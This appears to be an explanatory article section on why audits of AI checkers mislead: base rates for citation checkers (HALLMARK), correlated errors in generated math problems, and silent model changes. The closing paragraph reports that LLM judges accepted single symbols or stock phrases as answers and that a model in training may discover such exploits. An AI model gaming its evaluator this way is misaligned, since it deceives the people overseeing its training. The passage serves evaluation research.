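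If reviewers correctly checked a random sample of 57 of the 722 manuscripts and found no errors, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 36 were flawed. As with the tax answers, that limit is little help to someone relying on one particular result.

### Why most alarms can be false

Language models sometimes invent references, and scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 citations, some real and some with invented or altered details. On the part of the benchmark used for the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 91.6 percent of the false citations and 16.1 percent of the real ones. About 87 percent of its flags were correct.

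But 54 percent of the citations in that part were false. Kim and colleagues consider about 2 percent realistic for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, 10,000 citations would include 200 false ones and 9,800 real ones. Sonnet would flag 183 of the false ones and 1,578 of the real ones, so only about 10 percent of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but at 2 percent there are many more real citations for it to flag by mistake.

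The calculation is the same as for the precision ceiling, with flags in place of accepted answers. The table repeats it for several of the checkers, again with 10,000 citations, 2 percent of them false. The cascade first runs a program that compares each citation with databases, then passes only the uncertain cases to Sonnet.

| Checker | False citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
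|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 3% |
| Cascade | 99.0% | 3.7% | 198 | 363 | 35% |

The cascade's results are probably too favorable because the researchers developed its first stage alongside the benchmark. Even with these results, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. For at least half the flags to be correct, a checker that catches 90 percent of false citations could flag at most 1.8 percent of real ones.

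A checker can save work even if most of its flags are wrong. A person who examined only the 1,761 citations that Sonnet flags would check 18 percent of all citations and find 92 percent of the false ones. The flags do harm when an editor treats them as verdicts. If errors are independent, Sonnet has a 99.9 percent chance of flagging at least one reference in a paper with 40 real references, and the cascade has a 78 percent chance. According to Kim and colleagues, the organizers of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, rejected papers only for confirmed false citations and reported a significant false-alarm rate.

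Even with up to five database lookups per citation, GPT-5.1 flagged 47.8 percent of real citations as false, though it caught 96.7 percent of the false ones. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of the paper, although no database is complete.

The results also depend on what counts as a false citation. A reference to a real paper that names the wrong conference contains an error, but an editor may not consider it invented. When the researchers counted flags on several such types of error as false accusations, the first-stage program did better than the cascade.

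### Errors outside the audit

Errors may remain even when an audit finds none. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that writes new versions of mathematics problems along with their answers. Experts examined 209 of these new problems and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 1.4 percent at 95 percent confidence if the problems are independent draws. But versions of the same original problem share the program that calculates the answer, so one fault could affect them all. Counting each of the 149 original problems once raises the limit to 2.0 percent.

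That limit applies only to the kind of item the experts examined. When the same system produced harder versions of problems, 566 of 2,299 failed the first audit. The citation checkers also did worse on unfamiliar material. In the main test, where most papers dated from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41 percent of real citations. It wrongly flagged 76 percent of real citations to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended.

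An audit can also become outdated when a company changes the model behind a service. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same citations in May and September 2026, using the same model name both times. The share of real citations it flagged rose from 7.2 to 15.4 percent.

Testing a judge on ordinary wrong answers also shows little about how it will respond to a producer that looks for its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 percent. An auditor who tested only serious attempts would have missed this. A model in training may find such inputs by itself, so static audits may understate the problem. Gupta and Joshi found no study that directly measured by how much.
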